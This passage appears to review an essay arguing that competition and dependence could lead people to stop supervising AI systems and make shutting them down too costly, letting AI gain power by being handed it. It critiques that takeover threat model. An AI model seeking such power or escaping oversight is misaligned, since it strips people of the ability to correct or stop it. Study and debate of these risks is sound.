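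The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI systems. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply makes the trades. Once such systems reliably beat human traders, the firm that does not check can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. The same competition would discourage supervision elsewhere. Each improvement in AI would also make it harder to go back to working without it. If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI, up from 100 without it, switching the AI off would mean 100 more deaths a week.

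The essay gives reasons to doubt that governments would accept such costs in time. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, American officials considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and people dimmed their lights voluntarily instead. A shutdown of AI could last much longer, and would require rival governments to agree about a danger that experts still disputed.

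The argument is weakest where it moves from what is profitable for one firm to what a whole society will allow. Governments already require some profitable businesses to accept slow and expensive checks, and a firm that follows its AI blindly also bears the full cost of its mistakes. Kapoor and his co-authors would add that the transfer is likely to be gradual. It has begun, though. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

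The workers who have delegated tasks to AI systems can still take them back, so they have handed over labour but not yet authority. But nobody competed to give cartels or terrorists more responsibility, so the failures of those groups are almost no evidence about whether AI systems could gain power by being given it.
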